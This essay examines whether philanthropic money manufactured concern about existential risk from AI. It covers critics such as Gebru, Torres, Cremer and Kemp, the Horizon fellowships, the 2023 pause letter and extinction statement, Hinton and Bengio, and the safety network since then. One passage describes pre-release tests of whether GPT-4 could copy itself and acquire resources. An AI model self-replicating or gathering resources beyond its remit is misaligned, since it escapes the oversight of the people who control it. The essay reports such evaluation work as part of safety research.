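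### What the critics allege

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres blame a set of beliefs more than donors. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* they argue that these ideologies, which they connect with eugenics, motivate much of the effort to build AGI. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive was at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. DeepMind's founders, for example, started the company because they believed that superintelligence would be the most important event in history.

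Torres spent ten years in the movement and was still warning about superintelligence in 2017. But Torres's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that billionaires manufactured the concern, because in it the beliefs came before the companies.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. It covers both people racing to build AGI and people who want to stop them, so knowing that it applies to someone doesn't help much in predicting what they will do.

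Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They called the study of human extinction "commendable and overdue" but objected to its dominant "techno-utopian approach", which they described as built on transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being.

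Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, his definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity would never have reached its technological potential. Few people would agree, and Cremer and Kemp argued that a field that affects everyone should not rest on a view so few hold. They listed its main donors (Musk, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, and Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) and called the field "decidedly elitist".

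Cremer later said that the paper went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and that some senior scholars tried to stop it, largely because they feared that criticism would cost them their funding. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he was keen to fund such criticism. Both accounts may be accurate, since people who depend on a donor can censor themselves without being asked to.

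The criticism reached party politics before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022 the British journal *Renewal* interviewed Kemp after covering Labour for the Long Term, a group formed to lobby the Labour Party. In their introduction, Jones and Klemperer (2022) mentioned the movement's "worrying reliance on billionaires".

### The advisers in Washington

Politico's investigation made the most specific charge, which centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which American law allows. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A researcher at RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had sent about 40 congressional staff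 a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the plan was not yet final.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that such a policy would favor the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. He bought the shares in 2021, so they can't explain the grants his foundation had been making since 2015.

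The evidence on how Horizon chose its fellows is mixed. Both organisations said they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term risk. Yet in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had described considering people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity. Supporters and critics agreed that the programme had grown because Congress had so few technically trained staff. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

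Nearly all of this happened after 2021, but the earlier years had produced experienced people who were ready when Congress suddenly wanted advice on AI. Zwetsloot had worked at the Georgetown centre and Matheny had run it. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes it as the largest AI policy research centre in the United States, with more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022.

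### Could money have made the concern?

The argument is older than the donors' funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, 55 years before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". But donors can decide which old warnings people work on full-time.

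It is also normal for research to depend on patrons. John McCarthy popularised the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding request to the Rockefeller Foundation, which Ahmed described on Overthink as an example of hype. Gebru's institute opened in 2021 with support from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Depending on a single patron is less common, and before 2022 a safety researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to approach. Berger and Oehlsen reply that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed with it, and once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views. That contest was in 2023, so it doesn't show how free a junior researcher felt to disagree in 2019.

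The fall of FTX was a rough test of the claim that money was sustaining the concern. The Future Fund had been one of the field's largest donors for most of 2022, and it ended that November. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later, but the community grew. The test was rough because Open Philanthropy kept funding the field and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that the Future Fund ended.

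Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the broadest version of the charge that the concern was manufactured. It holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. This is largely right about who paid for the organisations, but it explains public fear much less well. Monmouth's 2015 poll had found just as much worry among people who had heard nothing about recent AI, and no donor's message had reached them.

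### Two letters and a taskforce

If the institutions of 2016–2021 mattered later, we would expect to find their people involved when AI risk became front-page news. Three events in 2023 make this fairly easy to check.

In March the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meanwhile the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November.

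| Event | Some of those with earlier ties | Some of those without close ties |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, politician Andrew Yang |
| Extinction statement | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis | Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, Congressman Ted Lieu |
| British taskforce | Jade Leung, Paul Christiano | Anne Keast-Butler, head of the intelligence agency GCHQ |

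The organisers of both texts came from the network. The Future of Life Institute had run the 2015 letter and the Asilomar conference. The Center for AI Safety was new, but its director, Dan Hendrycks, had held an Open Philanthropy doctoral fellowship, and Politico reported that the foundation gave the centre $5.2 million in late 2022. The pause letter's first footnote cites four familiar books, *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*. It also cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru and others, who publicly objected to the letter's focus on imagined future minds.

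The signatories are harder to classify. Of the first five names under the extinction statement, Yoshua Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had some earlier tie and Hinton did not. But counting Altman, whose company had taken a grant, requires a definition of "tie" so loose that it would include much of the leadership of AI. Organisers also put famous people first, so the top names are not a fair sample of the rest. Signatories without a tie had not necessarily changed their minds recently either, since Gates, for example, had said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence.

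Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" the regulation of advanced AI in Britain. That description fits the taskforce's technical work better than its oversight. Leung came from the network, and the taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a testing group within Christiano's research centre. But Bengio and Christiano were the only AI researchers among the seven members of the advisory board announced in September 2023. Most of the others came from national security, medicine or business.

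### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton is the strongest example of concern that arose outside the network. He had done as much as anyone to develop neural networks and had no known financial tie to the safety donors. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that. Large language models had changed his mind, partly because many copies of a digital system can immediately share what each has learned, which brains cannot do.

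Hinton already knew the argument, though. In 2015, according to a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, he told Bostrom that he did not expect such machines before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought governments would use them to terrorise people. He is the clearest case of someone who became a campaigner after a few months with the new systems, when eight years of books, grants and conferences had not persuaded him to.

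Yoshua Bengio fits neither column of the table. He signed the pause letter and the extinction statement and sat on the British taskforce's board. His institute had taken an Open Philanthropy grant in 2017, and he had sided partly with Russell in the 2019 debate with Yann LeCun. Yet he turned his research towards the danger only after ChatGPT and GPT-4. When he wrote about "rogue AI" in May 2023 and cited Bostrom, People of Color in Tech (2023) reported, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL. But the citation is weak evidence that he had adopted an ideology, because people who come late to a problem normally cite whoever wrote about it first.

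In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory for safer AI. Its first backers included Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Although Bengio's alarm came from the technology, he still had to turn to the old donors to fund his response.

Less famous people changed their views in the same way. Ahmed noticed that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. They had heard the argument for years from people they knew, but a survey in 2021 would have recorded them as unconvinced. Neither the earlier contact nor the new technology seems to have been enough on its own.

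### What the earlier years changed

Any answer here is a judgement about what would have happened without the grants and the books. It seems close to certain that there would still have been some alarm in 2023, because the public was already uneasy when asked, journalists had a startling product to write about, and Hinton would probably have spoken out.

Without the earlier work, the response would probably have been slower and taken a different form. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, which is close to the fourth step of Bostrom's argument. Someone had to think of that test and have the staff to run it before the model existed. Similarly, a government that wanted to hire specialists within weeks needed people who already worked on the subject. Without them, officials might well have turned first to experts on privacy,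 discrimination and competition, who were more numerous, and the laws that followed might have been different.

Comparing Britain with Canada gives this some support. Britain had the Oxford and Cambridge centres, a 2021 strategy that mentioned the risk from AGI, and a safety institute by November 2023. Canada had Bengio and Hinton but much less of the policy network, and it opened an institute a year later. But two countries are very weak evidence, and Britain also had DeepMind and a prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was keen to host a summit.

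Concern in the earlier years may also have helped bring about the systems that caused the alarm. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in November 2024 that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from the site. He has an obvious reason to think so, but Torres, who deplores the influence, says much the same. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety as a reason for starting their companies. If the concern hastened ChatGPT, it also hastened the public fear that made the concern famous. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, so someone would probably have built a similar chatbot anyway, though no one knows how much later.

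### Where the network stands now

Some of the oldest institutions have closed or changed their purpose. Oxford shut Bostrom's institute in April 2024, and that year MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy. In 2025 the British and American government institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Most of the people have stayed in the field, working for companies, governments and newer organisations.

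Researchers disagree about how closed the AI safety field still is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers worked mostly within their own groups. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a research world outside the universities, people worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed safety research and found a broad range of motives besides existential risk. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that has widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems, in response to complaints that it excluded outsiders. These findings are compatible if safety researchers now study more subjects but still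 work mainly with each other.

The network is more visible. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for the consensus. But the lists are meant to reflect influence, and a fifth may be about right by that standard.

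Its critics have become more varied too. Most of those Politico quoted in 2023 wanted Congress to deal with bias and privacy first. In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described the same fellowships and touched on limits on chip exports to China. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI's growing economic importance had created a "well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts. Between 2016 and 2021, too little had been at stake for anyone to fund such opposition.
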